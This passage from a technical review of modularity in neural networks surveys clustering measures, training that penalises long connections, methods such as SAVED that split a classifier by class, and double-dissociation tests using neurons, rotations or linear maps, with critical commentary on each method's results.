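| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.13 | not reported |

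In every network, clustering found more highly important pieces than chance would. But in three of the five, the typical piece mattered less than a random group, so a few pieces were important and many mattered little. The pieces also tended to respond together to a single image, though the result for the small convolutional network was not statistically significant. They mostly did not specialise in particular classes, such as cats or lorries.

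Duplicated neurons could explain some of this, since a group of near-copies would respond to the same image. Filan also tested VGG networks trained without dropout or penalties on large weights, which should contain fewer duplicates. Many of the scores were higher, so duplication is probably not the whole explanation. The tests don't identify what a group computes or how the groups work together, so Filan recommends using them to choose groups for closer study.

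### Training networks to keep connections short

If ordinary training leaves only faint clusters, researchers can change the training. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight. The method also swaps neurons within a layer when this lowers the total penalty. On small problems, it produced modules visible in a drawing of the network. For example, a network that learned two formulas with no inputs in common split into two separate halves.

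Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions by trial and error. Their cost is:

```
cost = λ × sum over connections of  log( (distance − 0.95) × |weight| + 1 )
```

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distances between neurons in adjacent layers run from 1 to about 1.41, so for small weights the penalty on the longest connection is about nine times that on the shortest. Because of the logarithm, a few strong connections add less to the penalty than many weak ones with the same total weight. Leaving distance aside, two weights of 1 add 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39, while one weight of 2 adds log 3 ≈ 1.10.

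The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and controlled an agent in three simple worlds. In the first, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid. In the second, it must reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is a three-dimensional version of the second. Soligo and colleagues trained the networks with the penalty, pruned them, and then trained them further without the penalty.

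The standard Louvain algorithm divided these networks badly. Its chance model allows an edge between any two neurons, but here only adjacent layers connect, so it tended to chop up modules that run through several layers. Inputs that feed many neurons caused further mistakes. The extended version leaves the inputs out at first and then attaches each one to the group it connects to most strongly. Next, it merges adjacent groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores:

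- isolation, the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside it (3/4 for each triangle above), averaged over groups
- correlation alignment, which measures how well the groups match a second division, based on which neurons' activities rise and fall together

With λ at 0.05, the extended method raised isolation from 0.70 to 0.92 and alignment from 0.28 to 0.57, averaged over the three tasks. These increases are partly expected, because the method searches for high values of these scores.

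The intervention tests are more informative. Soligo and colleagues disabled one module by setting all its weights to −50, then watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. In a key-finding network with a strong penalty, disabling one module cut up and down moves from 51% of all moves to 2%, and disabling the other cut left and right moves from 49% to 3%. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling the left-right module only reduced those moves from 50% to 28%, so the modules were less independent.

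Part of this result probably comes from the method of disabling modules. If a module contains the output neurons for up and down, large negative weights into those neurons will suppress the two actions whatever the rest of the module computes. Disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not raise the share of the agent's moves that ended in failure, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that the remaining modules still worked. It is not conclusive, because an agent that wanders for longer makes more harmless moves, and these lower the share that end in failure.

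At the penalty where modules first appeared, average reward fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but by only 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters. In a separate experiment with the video game Pong, the method found just one module, but the sparse wiring made a flaw easy to see. The network relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, which always followed the ball. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and trained new networks, which played almost as well.

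In the latest work, training adjusts the positions of the neurons together with the weights. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, 2026) gives each neuron three coordinates and connects neurons in adjacent layers only if they lie within a fixed distance of each other. The networks learned functions that Zhou and colleagues had built from small steps, so the researchers knew the correct parts in advance but did not give them to the network.

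Learned wiring reduced average error across training-set sizes, compared with fully connected networks, by 56% for functions made of independent modules and by 20% for a four-level tree of steps. It also did better than brain-inspired modular training. Fully connected networks had lower error when the target was a single function of many inputs, which could not be divided into parts.

Zhou and colleagues then grouped nearby neurons and drew an edge between two groups if more than half of the possible connections between them were active. They compared this graph with the true one using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of proposed edges that were correct with the share of true edges found. On average, trained networks scored more than three times as high as untrained or randomised ones. But for edges that start at an intermediate result, F1 was only 0.473, and missed edges were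 more common than false ones. Several graphs can compute the same function, so a mismatch isn't always an error. Still, the wiring only partly revealed the parts, even in small networks trained to have local connections. The networks in Zhou's experiments are also far smaller than the language models that researchers have trained with very few connections.

### The same function with different clusters

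Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, if we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, its output becomes ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this out. These two steps change the network's weighted graph but not the function it computes.

In the chain x → g → h → y, g and h are ReLU neurons and every weight is 1. The table shows the best division into two groups before and after rescaling one neuron.

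| Version | x–g | g–h | h–y | Best division | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | x, g / h, y | 0.667 |
| g rescaled | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | x, g / h, y | 0.053 |
| h rescaled | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | x, g, h / y | 1.005 |

Rescaling g makes the chain look almost thirteen times easier to divide, and rescaling h changes the groups themselves.

Filan ran into this problem when adding a reward for clusterability to the training objective, because the network could increase the reward just by rescaling its neurons. Filan therefore rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias added up to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to match. With this correction, the reward still lowered the average normalised cut of small pruned digit classifiers from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

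The main measurements of clusterability don't include this correction. Comparing a network with its shuffled copies doesn't solve the problem either, because shuffling spreads a rescaled neuron's large weights across many neurons.

As a side effect, the penalty in brain-inspired modular training fixes the scale of each neuron's weights. Suppose the penalty is I for a neuron's incoming connections and bias, and O for its outgoing connections. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes the total to cI + O/c, which is lowest when the two terms are equal. Training therefore favours one of the many equivalent networks. This makes the clusters more consistent, but there is no particular reason to think this version shows the true parts.

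Another solution is to cluster neurons by the correlation between their activities, which doesn't change when one neuron's activity is multiplied by 10. Filan tried this too and found no clear overall difference between correlation-based and weight-based clusters in the tests of importance and coherence, so the rescaling objection probably doesn't overturn those results. In the work of Soligo and colleagues, rescaling can change isolation but not correlation alignment. A drawback of using correlation is that two unconnected neurons can rise and fall together because they respond to the same input.

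### Why a cluster may not be a module

Even with the scale settled, a good score doesn't guarantee a narrow interface. Suppose we replace the single edge between the two triangles with nine edges of strength 1/9, one from each neuron in the first triangle to each neuron in the second. The total strength crossing the boundary is still 1, so the normalised cut stays at 0.286 and Q at 0.357. But if the edges run from the first triangle to the second, three values now cross instead of one. The scores miss this change because they add up strengths, whereas a description of the interface has to account for every value. A weak connection can also matter a great deal if the value it carries is large or the next neuron is close to switching on.

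Dense wiring doesn't imply a single function either. This network has two binary inputs and simply copies each to its own output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)         y1 = (h1 + h2 - 1) / 2
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2 + 1)     y2 = (h1 - h2 + 1) / 2
```

Here y1 always equals x1, and y2 always equals x2. These two computations are independent, but clustering can't separate them because every neuron connects equally strongly to every neuron in the next layer. The sum and difference of h1 and h2 encode the two inputs, but neither hidden neuron encodes an input by itself.

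Conversely, separately wired modules can serve a single function. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59 and found three modules running in parallel. All three contribute to the same answer, rather than each handling a different part of the problem, which they compare to majority voting. Removing any one module lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) studied how wiring relates to function in a hand-built example, using three measures of specialisation. All three rose as the wiring became more modular, but a network could have moderately high structural modularity and almost no specialisation. Subnetworks specialised reliably only when the connections between them were very sparse. The digit classifiers above have far denser connections between their ten groups, since most of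 each group's connection strength runs outside the group.

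## Splitting a classifier into one part per class

Clustering groups neurons by their connections, without showing what each group does. Researchers can also start with a function and look for the neurons that perform it. Classifiers suit this approach because their task is already divided into classes. A network that recognises the ten digits might split into ten parts, each determining whether an image shows a particular digit.

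In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split each of 16 small networks into one module per class. The networks recognised digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothes. To build a module, the method first runs up to 1,000 examples of its class through the network and removes the connections of neurons that these examples leave inactive, stopping before the network becomes too sparse. The remaining network assigns every image to that class because it can no longer recognise the others. The second step therefore restores connections that examples of other classes use, and the third merges the outputs for the other nine classes into a single "no". All ten modules then run on each image. If exactly one outputs "yes", the image is assigned to its class; otherwise, it is assigned to the class of the most confident module. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 points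 on average, but the modules still overlapped considerably, with an average overlap between 0.40 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Two modules from the same network could be reused together without retraining, and distinguished their classes about as well as a new network trained on those two classes. Pairing a digit module with a letter module from another network lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average. For the digit 1 and the letter I, accuracy was 57.0%, against 96.3% for a new network, probably because the digit module had only learned to reject other digits. Combining twelve modules, for the ten digits and the letters A and B, gave 83.40% accuracy, against 91.45% for a network trained from scratch. Replacing a module worked better in one test, where a new module for 5 raised the accuracy of a network trained on few 5s from 96.82% to 98.66%. Pan and Rajan later extended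 the method to convolutional networks. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) extended it to networks that read text step by step. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) describes how to train networks from the start so that they split well by class.

### Two conditions for a valid split

All this work judges a split mainly by its accuracy on test data, which can stay high even if the answers to difficult inputs change. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a stricter standard. They look at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the network's answer. A network has the property they call decompositionality if it can be split into parts that together agree with the original near this boundary, and if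 the parts are also smaller than the original and different from one another:

```
agreement:  Pr( split's answer ≠ original's answer | x is within τ of the boundary )  ≤  ε
overlap:    |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j|  ≤  γ       for every pair of parts i and j
reduction:  1 − |S_k| / |S|  ≥  η                 for every part k
```

S_k is the set of units that part k keeps, and S is the set of all units in the network. A unit can be a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel. If one part keeps neurons 1 to 4 and another keeps neurons 3 to 6, they share two of the six neurons they keep between them, so their overlap is 0.33. In the experiments, ε is 0.1, so the split may disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs near the boundary. γ is 0.5, so no two parts may overlap by more than 0.5, and η is 0.3, so each part must leave out at least 30% of the units.

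Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary in a large network, so Lee and colleagues use the logit margin instead. Logits are the scores a classifier gives to the classes, and the margin is the gap between the two highest. If the scores are 4.1, 3.9 and 0.5, the margin is 0.2. They count the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins as near the boundary. If a split gave different answers from the original network on 5% of these inputs and on no others, only 1% of all answers would change, which a test of overall accuracy might easily miss.

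They also prove that the split disagrees with the original on at most a share ε + δ of all inputs, where δ is the probability of a disagreement far from the boundary. The proof adds the disagreements near the boundary to those far from it, but it takes δ as given. δ still has to be measured, because deleting half of a network could change its answers anywhere.

### How SAVED searches for a split

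Lee and colleagues built a tool called SAVED that looks for a split and then checks it against the conditions. It works in four stages:

1. Create one part per class. Each part begins as a copy of the whole network and outputs two numbers, the score for its own class and the highest score among the other classes. The split's answer is the class whose part gives its own class the highest score, so at this stage it always matches the original.
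2. Collect inputs near the boundary. SAVED follows the gradient to find a small change to an input that flips the answer. It then tries the midpoint between the original and changed inputs, keeps whichever half still contains a flip, and repeats. Ten rounds bring the two inputs about a thousand times closer together. SAVED adds the results to the ordinary data.
3. Learn a mask for each part.
4. Combine the parts and measure their disagreement with the original, their overlap and their size.

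In the third stage, the network's weights stay frozen and only the mask changes. Each unit has an adjustable number that gives its probability of being kept. Gradient descent can't adjust an on-off switch directly, so the gradient calculation treats the switches as if they moved smoothly, although the network runs with them fully on or off. Training penalises wrong answers and the number of units kept, with a target of removing half. SAVED then deletes the unused units, leaving each part as a smaller network that can run by itself.

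Masks on frozen weights are an older idea. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) used them to select individual weights, then inverted the mask as a check. If a part is the only one that can do a task, the rest of the network should fail at that task but still do the others. SAVED's conditions don't include this check. They test whether a part is enough for its class, but not whether it is necessary. Removing parts in every combination would be a stricter test than inverting the mask.

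### One success and one failure on text

In the text experiments, Lee and colleagues tested a small version of BERT, an early transformer from Google, on DBPedia-14, which has encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and AG News, which has news stories in four. The table compares SAVED's masks with those of two pruning methods. Wanda keeps the weights whose size multiplied by their typical input is largest, and the mutual-information method keeps the units whose activity is most informative about the class labels.

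| Task | Method | Disagreement (limit 0.1) | Overlap (limit 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED | 0.0521 | 0.3629 | passes |
| AG News | SAVED | 0.2125 | 0.3950 | disagrees too often |
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED, starting from the largest weights | 0.1272 | 0.9223 | fails both |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 | overlaps too much |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole units | 0.3795 | 0.9885 | fails both |
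| DBPedia-14 | Mutual information, removing whole units | 0.3491 | 0.8668 | fails both |

Allowing for sampling error raises the two SAVED disagreements to 0.0636 and 0.2473, which doesn't change either result. Every part in these two splits left out half of the units.

A useful split must match the original classifier's answers and have parts that differ from one another. Wanda's split by single weights gave the original's answer on 99% of the low-margin inputs, but its 14 parts were nearly identical because the weights Wanda ranks highest are mostly the same for every class. Analysing all 14 would therefore reveal little more than analysing one. The four parts of the AG News split were distinct but gave the wrong answer too often.

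Even the successful split had a weak part. On low-margin inputs, the part for the best of the 14 classes disagreed with the original 1.65% of the time, the part for the median class 6.75%, and the part for the worst class 50.72%, which is no better than chance. Lee and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for their definition, because the final answer comes from comparing all the parts, and the others can make up for one part's errors.

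The way SAVED combines the parts may also hide errors. Suppose the original classifier gives a class a score of 4 and its nearest rival 3, while the part for that class gives them 4 and 4.5. The part wrongly rejects the class, but the combined answer uses only the 4. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right label, but a researcher studying the part alone would be explaining a decision the original doesn't make. A split meant for studying parts separately should therefore probably limit the errors of each part as well as the total.

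On AG News, all four parts did badly, with disagreements between 0.18 and 0.31. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be because each part has to cover a wider range of inputs when there are fewer classes, which would make it harder to remove half of the network. However, they note that the two tasks also differ in subject, vocabulary and how finely they divide their topics.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

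Randomly chosen masks would have almost the same overlap as the reported 0.3629, a comparison Lee and colleagues don't give. If two masks each keep a random half of the units, a given unit has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of being in both and a 0.75 chance of being in at least one, so the expected overlap is about 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33. More generally, random masks that each keep a share s of the units have an overlap of about s/(2 − s), which is below the limit of 0.5 as long as s is less than two thirds. SAVED aims to keep half the units, so random masks of that size would meet the overlap and reduction conditions.

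Parts this large can't be very separate. If fourteen parts each keep half of the network's units, the average unit belongs to seven of them. Even with the units shared out as evenly as possible, at least one pair of parts would have an overlap of 0.30 or more. The possible values therefore run from 0.30 to 1, and SAVED's 0.36 is slightly more overlap than chance would give. For the four parts on AG News, the lowest possible value is 0.20 and SAVED's is 0.395. Someone studying the DBPedia-14 classifier through its parts would have to read seven times as many units as in the undivided network, although many would be repeats.

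The success on DBPedia-14 still isn't trivial. Random masks would probably change far too many answers, and it takes some work to find masks that preserve the answers without all selecting the same units. But the overlap condition only excludes nearly identical masks, so meeting it doesn't show that BERT handles different classes in different places.

A highly redundant network could produce the same result. If many different halves of BERT can recognise a class, separate searches may end at different halves. The published training procedure does not compare masks with each other, although Lee and colleagues mention penalties for overlap as an option. Starting the search from the largest weights instead of treating all units equally raised the overlap from 0.36 to 0.92, so the overlap depends heavily on how the search begins.

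Repeating the search for the same class would help to distinguish between these explanations. If two masks for one class also overlap by 0.36, the differences between masks for different classes can't be attributed to the classes. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Seeing Through Circuits*. Their circuits for the same class, found from different samples of images, overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8 and were clearly more similar to each other than to circuits for other classes. Lee and colleagues don't report the overlap between masks for the same class in BERT.

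### Margin and distance can disagree

The definition concerns inputs close to the boundary, but the experiments select inputs with small logit margins, which can be different inputs. For example, a classifier with one input x and two classes might have a score difference of x when x is positive and 10x when x is negative. Its boundary is at 0. The input 0.5 has a margin of 0.5, while the input −0.1 is closer to the boundary but has a margin of 1. Selecting the smaller margin would therefore pick the input farther from the boundary.

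Lee and colleagues present a theorem that the disagreement measured on low-margin inputs differs from the disagreement near the boundary only by sampling error. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the average of the population it came from. But this sample comes from the low-margin inputs, so the inequality applies to the inputs near the boundary only if the two groups are the same, which the proof doesn't show.

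Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, worked out when the margin can safely replace the distance to the boundary. They call a model margin-consistent if sorting inputs by margin gives the same order as sorting them by distance. They proved that if a model lacks this property, there is at least one distance for which no cut-off on the margin picks out exactly the inputs within that distance of the boundary. They then tested image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. Margin and distance were strongly correlated in all but two of these models, with correlations of up to 0.86. The margin is therefore a reasonable stand-in for distance in some networks, but researchers have to check it for each one, and Lee and colleagues used standard models without this training.

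Text adds another difficulty, because no sentence is arbitrarily close to another. The boundary can only be defined on the vectors the model uses to represent words, and a point halfway between two such vectors usually doesn't correspond to any text. Some inputs that SAVED finds near the boundary may therefore be ones BERT would never receive.

The DBPedia-14 split still agrees with the original on about 95% of the inputs where BERT's top two scores are closest, and these inputs are worth testing in their own right. But the result is not a guarantee about the decision boundary.

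### Are language models easier to split than image classifiers?

Lee and colleagues also tried SAVED on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, but it failed on both. They were ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats them like tokens. Masks that removed whole units gave distinct parts but changed too many answers near the boundary. Removing single weights instead could keep more of the answers, but the parts became nearly identical. DeiT did better than ResNet, but the paper reports these outcomes only as passes and failures, so readers can't tell how close it came to passing.

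Lee and colleagues conclude from this that architecture determines whether a network can be split. They think BERT stores information about each class in a few separate places, whereas image classifiers spread it across features that many classes share. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because BERT was the only model used for the two language tasks, and it passed on only one. DeiT is also a transformer, so the data or the task may explain any real difference between it and BERT better than the architecture does.

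Finding a split that meets the conditions proves that the network has one, but the search can also fail on a network that has a valid split, as it did on DBPedia-14 when it started from the largest weights. Lee and colleagues describe decompositionality as a property of the network rather than the procedure, but they have tested only the procedure on AG News and the image classifiers.

Żukowska and colleagues searched a vision transformer for circuits that recognise individual classes, removing edges one at a time. To remove an edge, they replaced the value it carried with the value from a copy of the image in which the object had been painted over. For many classes, fewer than 10% of the edges were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. Related classes shared more edges, so the circuit for one breed of corgi was much more like the circuit for another breed than the circuit for a revolver. However,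 the main accuracy figure covers only images of the target class, and Pan and Rajan's first step showed that a network reduced with examples of one class may assign every image to that class. Żukowska and colleagues did find that two circuits combined could tell their classes apart.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested for this in larger relatives of DeiT-small, using equal numbers of images from the class and from other classes. Zhang replaced every node outside a circuit with its average value. The circuits for 100 classes contained 15% of the nodes on average. They matched the model's yes-or-no decision on about 90% of images, while random circuits of the same size matched it on at most 68%. Many classes rely on many of the same nodes. The nodes found in at least 90% of the circuits made up 2.7% of the network, about 14 times as many as random circuits would share.

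Zhang also tested whether each circuit contains the weights that its class in particular depends on. Removing 70% of the model's weights without retraining made it worse at recognising most classes. Restoring only the removed weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, totalled over all 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or from random places, undid at most 42%. This is good evidence that vision transformers have class-specific structure.

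Zhang's result doesn't directly contradict Lee and colleagues, because Zhang's test is easier in two ways. An average value can still carry useful background activity that deletion would remove, and Zhang used ordinary images rather than those with the smallest margins. Agreement of 90% on ordinary images would only just meet the limit Lee and colleagues apply to the most difficult fifth. Together, the results suggest that image classifiers contain parts that matter much more to some classes than to others, but nobody has shown that these parts can replace the network near its decision boundary.

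Zhang's results also bear on the clustering methods described earlier, because they show that wiring that divides more cleanly doesn't necessarily give each class a more separate part. Using Filan's measure, Zhang found that pruning 70% of the weights and then retraining doubled the gap in modularity between the model and its shuffled copies, from 0.27 to 0.54. Pruning 90% raised it to 1.03. But the circuits grew slightly, from 15.0% of the nodes to between 15.6% and 15.9%, and shared at least as much of their structure as before.

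A part can also give the right answer in a way that the full model never does. Transformers rescale their activity at many points, so if a researcher deletes some nodes, the rescaling amplifies the rest, and a few nodes can make up for the missing ones. Zhang limited the rescaling to prevent this. BERT has similar rescaling steps, so amplification may also explain the accuracy of some of SAVED's parts.

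### Parts that run side by side

Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that splitting a network makes it much easier to verify, meaning to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended. Their experiments don't include any verification, and they leave the question of whether splitting helps with it to future work. The idea is plausible because each part is half the size of the original, but there are 14 parts to check, and a proof about the split network would not automatically apply to the original on inputs where the two give different answers.

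When a classifier is split by class, all the parts receive the same input, and none passes a result to another. Each part produces a score, and a simple comparison picks the highest. The outputs are small, with only 14 scores to compare on DBPedia-14, but every part takes in the whole text. Inside the original network, a part's units also receive values from units that SAVED has deleted, so the parts don't have complete interfaces. In the terms used earlier, they are circuits found by fixing everything else at zero.

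Splitting a classifier by class duplicates any work that the classes share. If a network detects fur once and uses the result to recognise both cats and dogs, the cat part and the dog part each need the fur detector. A researcher might do better to treat the fur detector as a separate part that sends its result to the other two. If image classifiers share as many features between classes as Lee and colleagues believe, this could explain why the classifiers are hard to split by class, but they might still divide well in other ways.

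*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) gives a small example of parts that pass results to one another. The researchers trained one network on several arithmetic rules, with a penalty that pushed weights towards zero, and extracted masks for addition, multiplication and squaring. They then chained these parts to compute a(a + b) in two ways: adding and then multiplying, or computing a² and ab and then adding them. Without retraining, the chains did at least as well as the full network on this rule at two settings of the penalty. This shows that some learned parts can work on each other's results, but not that the full network computes a(a + b) in either way, because the researchers chose the order of the steps.

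## Choosing the units: neurons or directions

Nearly all the methods so far divide a network by sorting its neurons, channels or attention heads into groups. No such grouping can separate two computations that run through the same neurons, however good the search is. Researchers can choose other units, including pieces of weight matrices, single weights, or directions in a layer's activity. A network that seems to have no separate parts when divided using one kind of unit may have them when divided using another.

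For example, the network from the clustering section that copies its two binary inputs has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and outputs y1 = (h1 + h2 − 1) / 2 and y2 = (h1 − h2 + 1) / 2. For the inputs (1, 0), setting either hidden neuron to zero makes both outputs wrong. But y1 depends only on the sum h1 + h2, and y2 only on the difference h1 − h2. If we hold the sum at zero, y1 is always −0.5 while y2 stays correct. If we hold the difference at zero, y2 is always 0.5 while y1 stays correct.

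Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Either result alone is much weaker evidence that the two functions are separate, because one function may be more fragile than the other.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for double dissociations with three kinds of units. They multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix Q and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B, and a residual block for everything else. The three kinds of units correspond to three restrictions on Q:

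- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- A rotation (an orthogonal matrix, with QᵀQ = I) can mix neurons, but its axes stay perpendicular and it preserves all lengths.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and tilt the axes. It must be invertible, and its condition number, the largest stretch divided by the smallest, must stay below a limit.

Every permutation is a rotation in this sense, and every rotation is a bounded linear map. Here are three ways two neurons could store two values, a and b:

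| Activity (h1, h2) | Most restricted map that separates a and b | Coordinate for a | Coordinate for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | permutation | h1 | h2 |
| (a + b, a − b) | rotation | h1 + h2 | h1 − h2 |
| (a + b, b) | linear map | h1 − h2 | h2 |

The two coordinates in the last row aren't perpendicular, so no rotation can produce both. The map that produces them has a condition number of about 2.6, compared with 1 for any rotation. Without a limit on the condition number, a map could enlarge tiny differences in activity that the network hardly responds to.

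### Recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks

Saha and colleagues tested these units by ablation in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step. Each network had 256 neurons. Ten of the networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a context signal indicated which to report. The researchers found Q by training it with two simple readouts, so that one block held enough information to report the motion and the other enough to report the colour. They then ran the networks on new trials with one block set to zero at every step.

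They score the result with a double dissociation index:

```
DDI = max( min(drop in A when A's block is removed, drop in B when B's block is removed)
         − max(drop in B when A's block is removed, drop in A when B's block is removed),  0 )
```

These are the average accuracies with a linear map:

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
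| colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended one is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. The index can reach 1 in principle, but guessing gives 50% here, so we could expect at most about 0.37. Permutations and rotations scored near zero for every block size tried.

The last row shows that removing the residual block lowers accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, so the motion and colour blocks don't contain everything the tasks need. A full account of the network would also have to describe this shared block and how it exchanges values with the other two.

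In a second experiment, each network learned 11 tasks, with an input specifying which one to perform. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with no obvious steps in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1.

| Units | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
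|---|---|---|
| Neurons, sorted by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a guess succeeds one time in five. The intact networks were more than 95% accurate, so the softplus scores of 0.70 and 0.73 are close to the highest that reducing a network to guessing could produce. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied much more in one task than in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. A search for a better assignment of tanh neurons raised their index only to 0.08. The tanh networks therefore appear to have separate parts for these tasks when analysed by direction, but not when analysed by neuron.

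In the softplus column, the linear map found by the search scored lower than the rotation. The search must have missed the best linear map, which can't score lower than the best rotation because every rotation is an allowed linear map. Like the masks for BERT, these scores reflect only what a search found, and the best possible scores may be higher.

More flexible units could also produce meaningless separations, because a flexible enough map might split any network into any two functions. The controls suggest this didn't happen. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. Pairs of tasks that share their main computation, such as the same comparison with and without a delay, never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

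### Images and sentences

The evidence from image and language models comes from measuring retrieval. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and meaning, dissociate under ablation, but they didn't ablate anything in these models. In their discussion, they name a test of the models' behaviour as a natural next step.

For images, they trained Q on pairs that showed the same scene in different artistic styles, or different scenes in the same style. The test set combined 100 scenes with 100 styles. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style or its scene. The table gives results for Swin Base, a vision transformer. A style ratio of 7 means that neighbours in the style block shared the image's style seven times as often as neighbours in the content block, and 1 means no difference. The content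 ratio is the equivalent for scenes.

| Units | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

With shuffled labels, both ratios stayed close to 1. Most of the other image models showed a similar pattern, but in the ResNets both ratios were below 1.3 even with the linear map.

For sentences, the researchers checked whether each block retrieved paraphrases or sentences with the same grammar but different words. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, sorting neurons made neither block better than the other at finding the right kind of match. With a linear map, the syntax block found grammatical matches nearly twenty times as often as the meaning block did, and the meaning block found paraphrases almost five times as often as the syntax block did.

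These results show where the information is, but not whether the model uses it. In each of the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. The style block in Swin Base might be equally unimportant to the model's classifications. The retrieval tests also used one layer at a time, averaged over the whole image or sentence, so they can't show what passes from one layer to the next.

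### How activation functions mix directions

Even a double dissociation found by ablation doesn't establish that a network contains two separate subgraphs. A subgraph runs through many layers, and an activation function treats each neuron separately, whatever directions the researcher has chosen. Suppose a layer stores a and b as (a + b, a − b) and then applies ReLU:

| a | b | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Sum after ReLU |
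|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 3 |

Before the ReLU, the sum of the two neurons is always 2a, so the direction (1, 1) carries only a. After the ReLU, the sum is still 2a if a is at least |b|, but it is a + |b| if |b| is larger than |a|. The computational graph therefore has an edge from b to the node that was supposed to hold only a. If the layer had stored a and b in one neuron each, ReLU would have kept them separate for all values.

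The mixing is harmless if the values that cause it never occur. The copying network above also stores its inputs as a sum and a difference, but with binary inputs its ReLUs never receive a negative number, so they pass every value through unchanged. A researcher could therefore treat two directions as separate nodes over a stated range of values.

The recurrent networks test more than one layer, in a sense, because their activity goes through tanh or softplus at every step. If a task had needed values that the activation function had carried into the other task's block, setting that block to zero throughout would have impaired performance on the task. So the result is good evidence that the network can largely perform each task without the other's block. But zeroing a block at every step also removes any values that have leaked into it, so the index doesn't measure how many values cross between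 the blocks in the intact network, and a complete interface has to include those values.

The best unit may differ between parts of a transformer. Apart from some rescaling, the residual stream only adds vectors together. If we rotated it and adjusted all the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would compute the same function, so the stream's coordinates have no special status. Inside an MLP, the activation function gives neurons that status. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe each MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. Each neuron turns a value read along one direction into a change along another. Two subspaces of the stream would stay separate through an MLP if every neuron read from only one of them and wrote only to the same one. Nobody has shown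 this for the syntax and meaning blocks.

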